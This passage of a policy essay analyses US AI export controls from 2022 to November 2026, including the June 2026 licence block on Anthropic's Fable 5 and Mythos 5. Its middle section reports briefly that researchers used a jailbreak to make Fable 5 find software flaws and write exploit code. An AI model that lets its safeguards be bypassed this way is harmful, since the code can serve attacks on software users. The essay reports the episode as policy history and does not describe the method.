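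The case for applying the charge to the 2022 rule rests mostly on the backgrounds of the people who designed it. Several had worked at CSET with Open Philanthropy funding, and one of them, Chhabra, later joined Anthropic to work on national security policy. His move shows that he and the company agree on a good deal, but it came after the controls, and a company that wanted to influence and sell to the government had ordinary reasons to hire him. The text of the rule, which BIS aimed at China alone, gives the charge little support.

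Critics could point to the text of the 2025 framework for support. BIS wrote that AI could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, took its compute threshold from the reporting system created by Biden's order, and required licences for exports to countries that were not US rivals. Calling the framework "doomer" is still misleading, because its list of dangers did not include loss of control or extinction, and much of it was about keeping chips and models from China. BIS also cited assessments by the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, which are not known for links to effective altruism.

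The charge that concern about AI risk drove the chip controls has some basis for one of Biden's rules, but critics often apply it to all of them. Within about a year of dropping the AI Diffusion Framework, the Trump administration used export law because it feared what people might do with an AI model.

### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two closely related models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Only trusted partners could use Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra safeguards that limited what it would discuss in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic had warned that people could do serious damage with Fable 5 if it lacked those safeguards. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, called the subsequent block on foreign access the first export control on specific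 AI models.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check every user's nationality in that time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

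The letter did not explain the danger in any detail. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Spencer Fane reported that researchers at Amazon had used one to make Fable 5 find flaws in software and write code showing how to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other companies' models could find them without a jailbreak. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

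Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identified two legal grounds for the controls: the power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation against helping the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought there was some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for using that regulation to justify a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world.

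Commerce's authority to treat the use of a model as an export was also in doubt. A user who queries a model never receives its weights. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compared this with cloud computing, which BIS had traditionally regarded as a service outside its rules. Commerce might reply that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay expressed doubt that this possibility was enough to make ordinary access an export. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter.

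On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Ruwitch and Simon (2026) reported in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* that OpenAI agreed at about the same time to let the administration screen the users of its own new model. Commerce withdrew all the restrictions on 30 June. Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked the jailbreak more than 99 percent of the time, and had promised to look for security risks, report malicious use, and work with the government on standards for future releases. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

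The strongest reason to think concern about AI risk motivated this episode is that the government's actions would make sense even if only American companies could build advanced AI. An American company had built these models, and *Trump administration reverses restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (The American Bazaar, 2026) reported that the government was particularly worried about people using Fable 5 to prepare cyber attacks. The letter applied to Canadians and Germans as much as to Chinese citizens. It left out Americans, who could have used the same jailbreak, but export law gave Commerce little means of restricting them. The government settled the matter by getting better safeguards, which is consistent with a fear of misuse.

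But the danger, as publicly described, fell well short of a catastrophe. Distrust of Anthropic may also have mattered. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Kessler told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The 2022 rule followed months of argument between departments, so the letter is a poorer guide than that rule to what the government as a whole believed.

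The episode also suggests that an agency can have one reason for an export control and put another in writing. Commerce cited foreign military intelligence, while the reported worry was a jailbreak that anyone might use. The same could have happened in 2022. But in Anthropic's case the other reason came out within hours, while the designers of the 2022 rule have since given long interviews and still give China as the reason.

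### The rule of November 2026

The latest chip rule returned to the older approach. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes most of the gap that had let Chinese developers rent chips they could not buy. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre that the exporter knows will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even if those companies operate elsewhere through subsidiaries.

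A large amount means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, the measure BIS introduced in 2023. An H100 scores 15,824 points, so the limit equals about 760 of them. At full speed, those chips would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, so the limit is far below what a developer would need to train a leading model quickly. BIS exempted the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts, which it said do not pose the same threat to national security.

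The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS saw a higher risk of diversion there. Companies headquartered in the United States can still send chips to their own data centres in those countries if the exporter reports the shipments. A government worried about dangerous AI, whoever controls it, would have less reason to treat American companies differently.

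In its opening explanation, BIS wrote that access to so much computing power could support military and intelligence work. Its examples included "more effective weapons of mass destruction", cyber espionage and disruption, and disinformation. In January 2025 BIS had been concerned that novices might learn to make such weapons, but by November 2026 it was again writing about a rival improving its existing ones.

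| Measure | October 2022 rule | January 2025 framework, never enforced | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences to export model weights | Absent | Closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations | Removed |
| Limits on renting out AI chips | Absent | Some limits on training large models | Data centres serving companies from China and other embargoed countries |
| Licences for AI chips in most countries | Absent | Present, with exceptions for allies | Removed, but five countries added to the older list |
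| Safety or security conditions on buyers | Absent | Security conditions in riskier places | Checks on who owns and controls customers |

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) In 2021 the Treasury was the department most opposed to strict chip controls. Its change of position suggests that support for restricting China's access to computing power had spread well beyond the small group that designed the first rule.

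A spying scandal prompted the rule. According to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair* (2026), Huang resigned as head of Nvidia on 12 November after an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described the rule as the first policy response. The scandal may explain the rule's timing better than its content, since Morrison Foerster wrote that people in the industry had been expecting some of the changes.

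The Remote Access Security Act, which was pending in Congress in June 2026, would authorise BIS to regulate remote access directly, according to Mayer Brown. For now, BIS regulates it indirectly, by requiring a licence to ship chips or to change how a data centre uses them. BIS kept the worldwide reach that the 2025 framework gave the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so its licence requirements can apply to a chip made in Taiwan wherever it is going.
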